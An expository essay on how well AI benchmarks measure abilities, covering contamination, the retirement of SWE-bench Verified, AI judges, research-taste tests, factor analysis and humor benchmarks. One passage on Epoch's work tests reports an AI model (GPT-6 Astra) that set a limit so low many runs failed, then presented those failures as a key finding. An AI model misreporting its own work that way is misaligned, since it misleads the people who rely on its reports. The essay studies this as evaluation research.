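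Test items can end up in training data without anyone cheating, because people discuss popular benchmarks all over the internet and developers train models on much of it. Researchers also tend to keep the methods that raise a well-known score and drop the rest. Bean and colleagues note that, over the years, these methods come to fit the benchmark even if no item leaks.

Hardt compares the result to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed more. He proposes giving every model the same additional training on the task just before the test. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how any of the models would have done unprepared, which users often want to know.

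One way to detect these problems is to alter the test items, for example by changing a number so that a memorized answer becomes wrong. If scores fall, the model was relying on something in the original version. If scores don't fall, the testers have ruled out simple recall but not heavy practice on the same type of problem.

Researchers can also check for contamination by writing new problems. When researchers tested models on new problems similar to GSM8K's, scores dropped significantly, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. A drop could also mean that the new problems are harder, so it helps to have people attempt both sets.

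New test problems can also show that a model isn't relying on memorized answers. In *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes the results of TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra found the right answer 98% of the time. It could search the literature, but it can't have memorized solutions that nobody had published. However, the test only includes problems with a checkable final answer, so the result is little evidence of whether the model can choose problems worth a physicist's time.

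The third method is an audit, in which people examine the test items and scoring, or question a model to find out what it remembers. OpenAI's audit of its own coding benchmark is an unusually detailed example.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. Each problem comes from one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives a user's report of a fault and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that fixes it. The change must then pass two sets of tests that the model never sees. The first set contains tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed, and the second checks that nothing else has broken.

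Many problems turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a problem, and released the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company wanted such measurements to help it track and forecast how well models could act autonomously. Other developers soon quoted their models' scores on it too.

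In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the score and advised other companies to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the problems were to blame. It picked out the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

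- In 35.5%, the hidden tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. A programmer who fixed the fault but chose another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description had not requested. One description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three.
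- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

These percentages apply only to the 138 hard problems. They amount to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. If every other problem was sound, a perfect engineer with no inside knowledge and no lucky guesses would have scored about 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that models had already reached. A forecast of 95% would therefore have been largely a prediction that models would learn things the problem descriptions left out.

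There was evidence that models were learning the test's problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the gain of the previous six months, although earlier models may have solved some of them too.

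OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions. Google's model could recite details of a problem and its solution from the problem's identification number alone. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have given hints, so a second AI model checked the strongest cases for them.

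This procedure shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI's conclusion that improvements "increasingly reflect" exposure to the benchmark therefore goes a little beyond what the recitations show, and depends more on cases like the 31 problems. Those cases show how two sources of irrelevant variance can work together. The tests were so narrow that even a good programmer had to know an arbitrary name to pass, and the models had learned that name through contamination.

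SWE-bench Verified also underrepresents software engineering. It covers repairing reported faults in 12 Python projects, but not designing a new program, working in other languages or finding out what a customer wants. Better tests would not have fixed these gaps. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which its procedure found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It also argued for tasks that experts write privately, with trained reviewers grading each solution as a whole. This would prevent the "get_annotation" problem, because a reviewer can recognize a good solution that uses an unexpected name. But reviewers cost more than automatic tests, and they disagree with each other.

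### When somebody has to judge

AI judges cost less than human reviewers, and 17.1% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used them for at least some scoring. Besides preferring long answers, AI judges tend to favor answers by AI models over human ones, and Hardt reports that they are biased in their own favor. Researchers can correct for this by having people grade a sample, estimating the judge's errors from it, and adjusting the remaining grades. This works less well when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge. According to Hardt, even the best correction then helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would. For example, 100 human grades combined with any number of AI grades would be at most as precise as 200 human grades, which have about 30% less statistical error than 100.

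Human grades also have limits, which are easiest to see in tests of loosely defined abilities such as research judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. No answer key exists, so it used the preferences of ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field.

An AI model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To check a preference between proposals, Baig and colleagues compared it with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had taken no part in the discussion. At first the preferences agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

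The discussions did not improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterward. It rose to 68% only for the 65 of 353 comparisons in which the researcher felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, with estimated human agreement of 77%.

This selection made the labels more consistent but probably made the test less representative. Researchers spend much of their time on proposals that sensible colleagues disagree about, and the filter removes most of those. In the transcripts, about 37% of disagreements came from causes that more time might have fixed, such as misreading a proposal or not knowing earlier work. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that each proposal got about ten minutes, and doubted that this was enough for a considered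 opinion. Another 44% of disagreements came from different expectations about what would work or different views of what mattered, which suggests how much the filter removed.

Disagreement among researchers also limits what a score can show. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability p. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement rate of 77% means that p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77, which makes p about 0.87. A model that always chose the better proposal would then match the labels 87% of the time. That figure would be higher if the confident researchers who supplied the labels were more accurate than those who checked them. But a model that scored 99% would probably be predicting these particular researchers' mistakes as well as their correct judgments.

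In August 2026, no model came close to the human score of 77%. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, with 60%, and the others scored within the range expected from guessing. The test has so few pairs that each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so it can't reliably rank the models, but the gap between Fable and humans is probably real.

Something other than judgment may explain some of that gap. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they and the researchers had been instructed not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable scored 69%. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 60%, Fable got only about a quarter of the other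 18 right, worse than guessing. Hiding the question raised models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark released in October, defines research taste as the ability to pick problems, design experiments and interpret results, but measures only the experimental part. Each of its eight tasks sets a fixed problem in AI research. The model decides which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent, the same for every model, writes the code, so the model's programming skill does not affect the result. Sherburn keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. A model that matches the best human expert's result with half the compute is scored as having twice the taste. By this measure, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has 2.3 times the experts' taste (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

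The measured trend depends on the scoring rule even within TasteVal. Measured by computing saved, the best models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Measured by the quality of the final result, it has doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. When extra computing improves results only slowly, it takes much more computing to get a slightly better result, so the two measures can differ even if both are calculated correctly.

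TASTE and TasteVal don't contradict each other, because choosing a project and running experiments on it may be separate abilities. A November test in political science, Hall and Myers's *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), also suggests this split. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Someone who predicted in January that AI would match experts' research taste by the end of the year could cite TasteVal as proof, and a skeptic could cite TASTE.

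## Whether scores relate to other measures and to real outcomes

If choosing a research project and running its experiments are separate abilities, a model may be good at one and poor at the other. Researchers can investigate this by scoring many models on several tests and seeing which scores correlate. High correlations between measures of the same construct are convergent evidence, and low correlations between measures of different constructs are discriminant evidence. They can also check criterion validity, which is how well a score predicts an outcome that matters outside the test, such as whether an employer would accept the work.

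### Two abilities and two kinds of judge

Two tests may correlate only because they use the same method. For example, someone who tends to agree with every statement will score high on two questionnaires, whatever they are about. As a remedy, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) that researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table.

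In an invented example, forty AI systems each write a set of jokes and a set of persuasive essays. People rate both sets, and so does an AI judge, so every system gets four scores.

| | Humor, people | Persuasion, people | Humor, AI judge | Persuasion, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor, people | (.80) | | | |
| Persuasion, people | .70 | (.80) | | |
| Humor, AI judge | .35 | .25 | (.80) | |
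| Persuasion, AI judge | .25 | .35 | .70 | (.80) |

The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, which here means how closely each score agrees with itself when the testers repeat the measurement.

Campbell and Fiske would start with the two correlations of .35, where people and the AI judge rate the same ability. These should be well above zero, but they are only modest. They should also be higher than .25, the correlation between different abilities rated by different judges, and they are, but only slightly. Finally, they should be higher than .70, the correlation between different abilities rated by the same judge, but they are only half that. A system's humor score from people predicts its persuasion score from people much better than it predicts its humor score from the AI judge.

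We can estimate how much each influence matters if we assume that every score is a sum of independent parts. Scores for different abilities from different judges still correlate .25, so all four scores share about 25% of their variance. Sharing an ability adds .10 to the correlation, and sharing a judge adds .45. The remaining 20% of the variance is chance. So only about 10% of the variance in a humor score is specific to humor.

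The correlation between humor and persuasion ratings more likely reflects what each kind of judge rewards than a real link between the two abilities. People may reward something in both kinds of writing, such as a confident tone, and the AI judge may reward something else, such as length. A real link should also appear when people rate the humor and the AI judge rates the persuasion, but that correlation is only .25. The testers could check this by adding a method with different weaknesses, such as recording how often a live audience laughs and how much money readers of an essay give to the cause it supports.

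The same reasoning applies to ordinary benchmarks. Kearns gives the example of MATH and FrontierMath, two sets of mathematics problems. If models' MATH scores correlate no better with their FrontierMath scores than with their scores on geography trivia, the results are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability. They may only show that some models are better at benchmarks.

### The limit set by noise

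A low correlation between two measures of humor could also mean that the measures are noisy. If r(xx) and r(yy) are the reliabilities of two tests, the correlation between them can be no higher than this:

r(xy) ≤ √(r(xx) × r(yy))

Chance errors don't correlate with anything, so the observed correlation between two tests is the correlation between their error-free scores multiplied by √(r(xx) × r(yy)), where r(xx) and r(yy) are the tests' reliabilities. The correlation between error-free scores cannot exceed 1, so tests with reliabilities of .6 and .7 can correlate at most √0.42, or about .65. A correlation of .60 between them is close to that maximum and suggests that the tests measure almost the same thing, even though a researcher might find it disappointing.

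In the example with jokes and essays, every reliability is .80, so the limit is also .80. Dividing .35 by .80 gives an estimated correlation of .44 between error-free humor scores. Noise therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement between people and the AI judge.

Doubling a test's length with similar items changes its reliability from r to 2r/(1 + r). If two tests have reliabilities of .6 and .7, doubling both raises those to .75 and .82, and raises the maximum correlation between the tests from .65 to about .79. But researchers can account for this limit only if they know the reliabilities, and few of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with estimates of uncertainty. Without that information, researchers can't tell whether two benchmarks correlate weakly because they measure different abilities or because one has too few questions.

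### Looking for abilities behind the scores

Four scores produce six correlations, which anyone can read from a table, but 19 benchmarks produce 171. Psychologists summarize large tables like this with a factor model, which explains many scores by a few unobserved abilities:

x = Λη + ε

- **x** is the list of one AI model's scores on all the benchmarks.
- **η** (eta) is the list of its abilities, which researchers call factors. There are fewer of these than benchmarks.
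- **Λ** (lambda) is a table of loadings, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each factor. A loading is the amount by which a score rises when the factor rises by one unit.
- **ε** (epsilon) is whatever affects one benchmark alone, such as confusing instructions or luck.

Suppose the scores and factors all have a standard deviation of 1, and algebra and geometry benchmarks have loadings of .8 and .7 on a single factor. The two benchmarks should then correlate .8 × .7, or .56. Researchers start from the correlations and look for loadings that would produce them. In an exploratory analysis, they let any factor affect any benchmark and name the factors afterward. In a confirmatory analysis, they decide beforehand which benchmarks each factor can affect, then check whether the data fit.

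Ryan Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), ran an early exploratory analysis on 29 language models. They found three factors, which they called language modeling, reasoning and comprehension. The fit was poor, as they expected from so few models. It scored .70 on a common index that runs from 0 to 1, where researchers usually want at least .90. The comprehension factor correlated .70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

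In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac ran a confirmatory analysis on 591 models from a public leaderboard. They first grouped the benchmarks by a theory of human abilities, but the fit was not acceptable. The version that fit had a factor that affected every benchmark and accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores. They named this factor "Artificial General Ability", by analogy with general intelligence in people.

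Kearns suspected that this general factor was mostly model size. Psychologists' statistical models don't include size, because people have no equivalent of a parameter count. But larger language models tend to do better at almost everything, so a factor analysis that leaves out size will probably make its effect look like an ability. Kearns tested this on 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks chosen because earlier language models did worse than people on them. The sets cover subjects such as logic, sarcasm and dates.

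The ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Size alone explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then let each ability depend directly on the logarithm of the parameter count. Kearns also replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, because scores can't fall far below guessing or rise above 100%. With both changes, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks such as sarcasm and judging causes, and the third on keeping track of several steps.

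Kearns's results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the general factor was an illusion created by size. Without any information about size, the S-shaped curve split the dominant factor in almost the same way (41%, 37% and 14%). Adding size improved two statistics that reward simple explanations, but slightly worsened three other measures of fit. If size explains 47% of a factor, it leaves more than half unexplained. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell only from .64 to .48. Some of the remaining correlation may come from the amount and quality of training data, which the analysis did not include.

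Kearns also checked whether the new factors helped predict scores. He left out one task at a time and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He then used the 80% of models that did worst on the left-out task to predict the scores of the top 20%.

| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Abilities estimated with size and measurement error | 1.16 |
| Abilities estimated by a method that ignores measurement error | 1.47 |
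| Size alone | 3.56 |

Each set of ability estimates predicted much better than size alone. The difference between the two sets was not statistically significant (p = .64), and about 70% of it came from one task. The new method was better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but if each task were a 50/50 chance, it would win at least 12 about 18% of the time.

The large number of models is less reassuring than it looks because many models on the leaderboard are variants of one another. Ilić and Gignac had reduced an earlier list of 3,862 models to 591, partly by removing near-duplicates. Kearns kept nearly all the models on the leaderboard, though they had only 64 distinct architectures. The method also needs parameter counts, which developers of the leading closed models don't usually publish. Still, Kearns gives forecasters a good reason to be careful with general factors. A factor that rose because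 developers built larger models might stop rising if developers stopped making them larger, and forecasters couldn't tell that from the name "Artificial General Ability".

### One question at a time

A factor analysis of benchmark scores treats each benchmark as a unit, although its questions may depend on different abilities. Item response theory, another method from psychology, estimates what each question contributes. In a common version, the probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is:

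p(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−α(θ − β)])

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly, β is the question's difficulty, and α is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. With five answer choices, c is 0.2, and a model whose ability equals β has a 60% chance of answering correctly. If α is 2, that chance is about 30% for a model one unit below β and about 90% for a model one unit above it. If α is 0.5, the chances are about 50% and 70%, so the question is much less useful for telling which model is better.

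*BenchMIRT*, released by the nonprofit AI laboratory Ai2 on September 1, 2026, extends this method to several abilities at once. The researchers analyzed results from 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was supposed to measure. They found two main dimensions, which matched safety and general reasoning, and the same two appeared each time they repeated the analysis.

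Most benchmarks lined up with their intended ability, but a few did not:

- **BBQ** tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, and researchers usually group it with safety benchmarks. Its scores followed general reasoning much more closely than safety. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model can get it wrong by losing track of who is who.
- **WMDP** tests dangerous knowledge, for example about biological agents. Ai2 counted failing to provide the knowledge as the better result, so models that reasoned better got lower scores.
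- **HarmBench** tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Its questions about crimes such as phishing lined up with safety, but its questions about copyright, such as requests for song lyrics, did so much less.

This is useful discriminant evidence because it shows what a higher score might mean. A forecast that AI will become less biased, with BBQ as the indicator, may turn out to be right only because models got better at following a story.

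Safety and general reasoning were the most likely dimensions to find, because six of the 16 benchmarks tested general reasoning and the other ten came from a set of safety tests. The program might have found others if the benchmarks had also covered humor and persuasion, so the result doesn't show that AI models have only two abilities. Repeated analyses of the same results gave the same answer, which is evidence of reliability, but the names "safety" and "general reasoning" are the researchers' interpretation.

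### Do AI abilities follow the human pattern?

Researchers can borrow a list of abilities from psychology instead of discovering them from scratch. They usually choose the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human mental abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains narrow abilities, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. The top level is a single general factor, which explains why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Freiesleben suggested this theory as a starting network for AI.

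Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues built a measure on this theory in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the range and level of mental abilities of a well-educated adult. They divide these abilities into ten areas, each weighted 10%, including general knowledge, mathematics, long-term memory and speed. On this measure, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%.

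The definition is much clearer than "AGI" alone because it shows exactly where a system falls short. The total is harder to interpret. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. In a person that combination would suggest a brain injury, but in the total the high score offsets the zero. A reader commenting on an Epoch AI post, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), noted that a formula that penalizes uneven scores lowers GPT-5's total from 57% to about 24%. The reader added that GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of the projects in a test of 240 real freelance jobs. Neither formula is wrong, but a forecast that AI will reach 90% would mean very different things under each.

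Tom Sühr, Florian Dorner and colleagues object to the whole approach in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025). Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A psychological test is an instrument that researchers have calibrated on a particular human population.
2. The evidence that its scores measure a trait such as intelligence comes from that population.
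3. AI systems don't belong to that population, and their scores can change for reasons that hardly affect people, such as contamination or a trivial rewording of the question.
4. So an AI system's score on the test is not a measurement of the trait until someone has validated the test for AI.

In earlier work, for example, some of the same researchers found that language models taking personality tests often agreed both with a statement and with its opposite, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". Those answers would produce a middling extraversion score, but it would be odd to say that a person or model who gave them was moderately extraverted.

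Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They gave four older language models a questionnaire about Amazon's product recommendations, of a kind used to measure how useful and easy to use people find a technology. The answers mostly showed the convergent and discriminant patterns that researchers look for in people, although LLaMA-2's fell short on convergence. But each model was shown its own earlier answers before the next question, so it could have produced high correlations by staying consistent with them, without having anything like an opinion. The study also used only a questionnaire, so Campbell and Fiske's approach could not separate the trait's effect on the scores from the method's.

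Sühr and colleagues are right that a human test needs new evidence before anyone reads an AI system's score as a trait. Their argument applies less to someone who only wants to know whether AI can do the tasks on the test. The theory of human abilities is a reasonable checklist of what to test, even if AI abilities aren't related to each other as human ones are. It is much less reliable for inferring one score from another, since Ilić and Gignac could not fit it to their models.

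Even the checklist has gaps, because psychologists design tests around the ways people differ and leave out things that practically everyone can do. In early 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI asked an AI agent to copy an article from one website to another. The agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes. No intelligence test checks for this error, because people almost never invent footnotes when copying an article.

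### Predicting real work

An employer can avoid much of this dispute by checking only whether a score predicts good work.

Epoch AI has unusually direct evidence because it publishes a widely used index and also tests models on tasks from its own work. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch's researchers also gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to automate the task.

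Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in that round. In November, Hong reported that Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor. The two newer models were roughly tied on the index, so someone using it to choose between them would not have expected the 17-point difference.

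One possible reason is that a single index number doesn't show where each model is stronger. Lee broke down the index for the earlier pair in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. Small differences in the overall index also may not mean much. By October 23, Fable 5.1's score had risen from 164 to 166 although the model was the same, presumably because Epoch had added new benchmark results.

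The software engineering part of the index agrees with at least one outside test. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) used problems from companies' private code, which models could not have found on the internet. Fable 5.1 came first, succeeding in 38.8% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra came second. But the test has only ten problems. If a model always solved some problems and never solved the others, the standard error of its score would be about 15 percentage points, no matter how many times it tried each one.

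Another test of professional work ranks models differently from Epoch's. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) gave models 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they considered it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expected the most advanced models to be most valuable, whereas Epoch chose the work of a small research organization. Both tests use realistic work, so a benchmark can predict performance on some kinds of real work and not others. GDPx is probably more relevant to a chip designer, and Epoch's test to a research institute.

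Hong and colleagues warn that an average score of 65% on a work test doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because models may be meeting the easier requirements. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return any answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An employee would have to redo that work even if it met most of the other requirements.

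An average score can rise a lot before the work becomes usable. Suppose a task has ten essential requirements and a model meets each one independently. At 65% per requirement, it meets all ten about 1% of the time, and at 82% about 14% of the time. It would have to meet each requirement about 93% of the time to produce an acceptable result in half its attempts. Real requirements aren't independent, but this pattern would help explain how a model can improve by 17 points and still not meet the employee standard.

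Scores also depend on which tasks testers choose. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This is sensible for a test meant to stay difficult. But if testers remove each task that models master, models will keep failing the tasks that remain, so forecasters shouldn't read a long run of failures as a lack of progress.

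### Why the best models are hard to rank

Epoch's index could still be useful despite the near tie. A score can predict performance well across all models but separate the top few poorly, because a correlation shrinks when the things compared are similar. Height, for instance, matters a great deal in basketball but is a weaker guide to which professionals are best, since nearly all of them are tall.

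Let r be the correlation across all models, and u the spread of scores among the top models divided by the spread among all models. If the relation is a straight line with equal scatter throughout, the correlation among the top models is:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r is .80 and the top models have a quarter of the full spread, r′ is about .32. So the index could be a poor guide to which of two November releases to buy, even if it is excellent for predicting whether a 2026 model will do better work than a 2023 model. Forecasts about which company will have the best model depend on comparisons between top models released around the same time.

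Real outcomes can also fail to match a score for reasons that have little to do with AI's abilities. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses realistic tasks from many occupations. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it, but Epoch AI noted that the economic effects of AI were still muted. Some of the gap may exist because the benchmark's tasks are cleaner than real jobs. That same month, Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI three of his own tasks, and it failed all three.

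But economic effects also depend on prices, laws and how quickly companies reorganize. Ho adds that when AI takes over one part of a job, people move to the parts it can't do. If AI wrote better questions for Epoch's podcast, for example, the staff would focus on asking good follow-up questions during the recording. A benchmark could therefore measure an ability accurately but predict economic growth poorly, so weak growth alone doesn't show that the benchmark fails to measure the ability.

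### When developers aim at the measure

A strong correlation between scores and real work in past models may not hold for future ones. Campbell, who devised the matrix with Fiske, later warned that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it. Training an AI model toward a test can make its score a worse indicator of real work even if nobody cheats.

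Suppose a model's benchmark score is A + T, where A is its ability and T is what it gains from practice on that kind of test. The quality of its work is A + N, where N is everything else that affects the work. Suppose also that A, T and N are independent and that, among past models, A has a variance of 9 and T and N each have a variance of 1. The correlation between score and quality of work is then 9/√(10 × 10), or .90.

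Now some developers start training hard on the benchmark and others don't, so the variance of T rises to 16. The correlation falls to 9/√(25 × 10), or about .57, even though the benchmark, the work and the spread of ability haven't changed. A high score is now a weaker sign of high ability because it often comes just from practice.

If every developer instead trains equally hard, T is the same for every model and the correlation rises to about .95. This result is more misleading, because the benchmark ranks models better than before while every score overstates the quality of the work, judged by the past relation between scores and quality. Someone choosing between two models could still rely on the ranking, but a forecaster would be badly misled if they had worked out from past models that a score of 90% meant usable work and had written a question about when AI would reach 90%.

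Practice can also raise A, and then the work improves along with the score. Finding out whether this has happened requires measuring the work again with the new models.

Ana could run such a check for her comedy forecast in 2026 by collecting one-liners and scripts from twenty AI systems and seeing whether the systems with the best-rated one-liners also write the scripts that producers prefer. A high correlation would give Ben a reason to take the one-liners more seriously. But by 2028 developers may have trained their systems on jokes that strangers rated, and on hardly any scripts that producers liked. Ana could therefore specify in the forecast question that producers will also read scripts from several of the 2028 systems, including some whose one-liners were rated poorly. If the scripts from those low-rated systems are just as good as the scripts from the top-rated ones, the ratings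 no longer predict what Ben cares about.

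## Humor

"Humor" covers at least five abilities, and each needs its own test. Ana compares one-liners with scripts as if being funny were one ability that shows up in two kinds of writing. But people also credit someone with a sense of humor for getting jokes, knowing which joke is best or making a room laugh.

| Ability | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Recognizing a joke | Say whether a sentence contains a pun |
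| Explaining a joke | Say why a cartoon's caption is funny |
| Ranking jokes | Pick the caption that more readers liked |
| Writing jokes | Write a caption that readers like |
| Being funny live | Keep an audience laughing for ten minutes |

A critic may explain and rank jokes expertly without being able to write one. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*, similarly divide research on cartoons and memes, and warn that getting better at labeling humor does not automatically make a model better at explaining or producing it. The film task in the Marcus–Brundage bet, where a system has to know when to laugh, mostly tests recognition.

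### Recognizing a joke

A program can often recognize a joke by its form. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) tested for this using puns altered so that the joke no longer worked. One set contained 632 puns and a copy of each with one word changed or removed. For another set, they collected 128 puns, including some they wrote themselves, and rewrote each as a similar text without a pun. For example, "What did the buffalo say to his son? Bison" became a question with the answer "I do not know."

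The models' F1 scores combine the share of puns each model finds with the share of its "pun" verdicts that are correct.

| System | Established set of puns | One word altered | New puns, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (best prompt for each set) | 93% | 83% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (best prompt for each set) | 91% | 79% | 79% |
| RoBERTa, trained on the established puns | 93% | 66% | 64% |

Half the texts in the two altered sets contain puns, so a program that always answered "pun" would find all of them and be right half the time. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.5 × 1/(0.5 + 1), or 67%. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, did no better. It had probably learned patterns such as "Old ... never die", which many puns in the established set share. GPT-4o had clearly learned more, but replacing a pun's key word with a random one, such as "attention" with "ukulele", could still mislead the larger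 models. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Explaining a joke

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said of AI in a 2025 podcast that "if it can say why a joke's funny, it really does understand". Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) quote the remark in *Who's Laughing Now?* and argue that explanations should be taken seriously because a system is very unlikely to produce a coherent one by accident.

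Much of the evidence comes from The New Yorker's caption contest. Each week the magazine publishes a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in more than 6,000 suggestions. In 2023 Jack Hessel and colleagues built a benchmark from the contest with three tasks: matching a caption to its cartoon, picking the better of two captions, and explaining why a caption is funny. People did far better at these tasks than the models of the time.

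By 2025 models could explain most of the captions. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) lists one to three facts that any correct explanation must include for each of about 300 cartoons. In one cartoon, a politician tells a crowd of woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." The explanation has to mention that people call politicians weasels and that the word is also meant literally here. The models read a description of each cartoon, so the test did not depend on their ability to interpret images. OpenAI's o3 included 87.5% of the required facts, although no model scored above 60% on a harder subset.

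GPT-4o graded the explanations. Compared with human graders, it accepted 14.8% of those it should have rejected and rejected 6.5% of those it should have accepted. If it made errors at the same rates on o3's explanations, o3's score of 87.5% is too low, although Narad and colleagues conclude that the scores are upper bounds. The true share of facts that o3 explained, t, would satisfy 0.875 = 0.935t + 0.148(1 − t), which makes t about 92%. The grader would have wrongly rejected more explanations than it wrongly accepted because good explanations were so much more common than bad ones.

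The scores also closely tracked those on other reasoning tests. The rank correlation with ARC-AGI was .943 after Narad and colleagues left out OpenAI's o-series, some of which had trained for ARC-AGI. Six models would give exactly this value if their two rankings differed only by a swap of two adjacent models, so the figure probably comes from very few models. Still, a model that had learned to reason only from mathematics and other technical problems did nearly as well as one with broader training. Explaining these captions may therefore need little beyond general reasoning and knowledge, so high scores are weak evidence of a separate sense of humor.

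Cartoons are also only one kind of joke. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) collected 600 jokes, 150 of each of four types, and had eight models explain them all. One of the three researchers scored every explanation from 0 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness, and an explanation counted as good if it got at least 4 on both. Two students rescored a sample, and the verdicts on whether an explanation was good agreed 80.5% of the time.

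Puns on a word with two meanings were the easiest to explain. Puns on words that merely sound alike were harder, probably because models learn from spelling. Jokes from Reddit were harder still, whether they required general knowledge or knowledge of the news. One was about the "Tide Pod Challenge" of 2018, in which teenagers dared each other to eat laundry detergent. GPT-4o identified the reference, but the smaller GPT-4o Mini explained the joke by saying that teenagers are messy eaters. Overall, the odds of a good explanation were about 5.5 times as high for the larger models, but none of them was reliable on all four types of joke.

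### Predicting what a crowd will like

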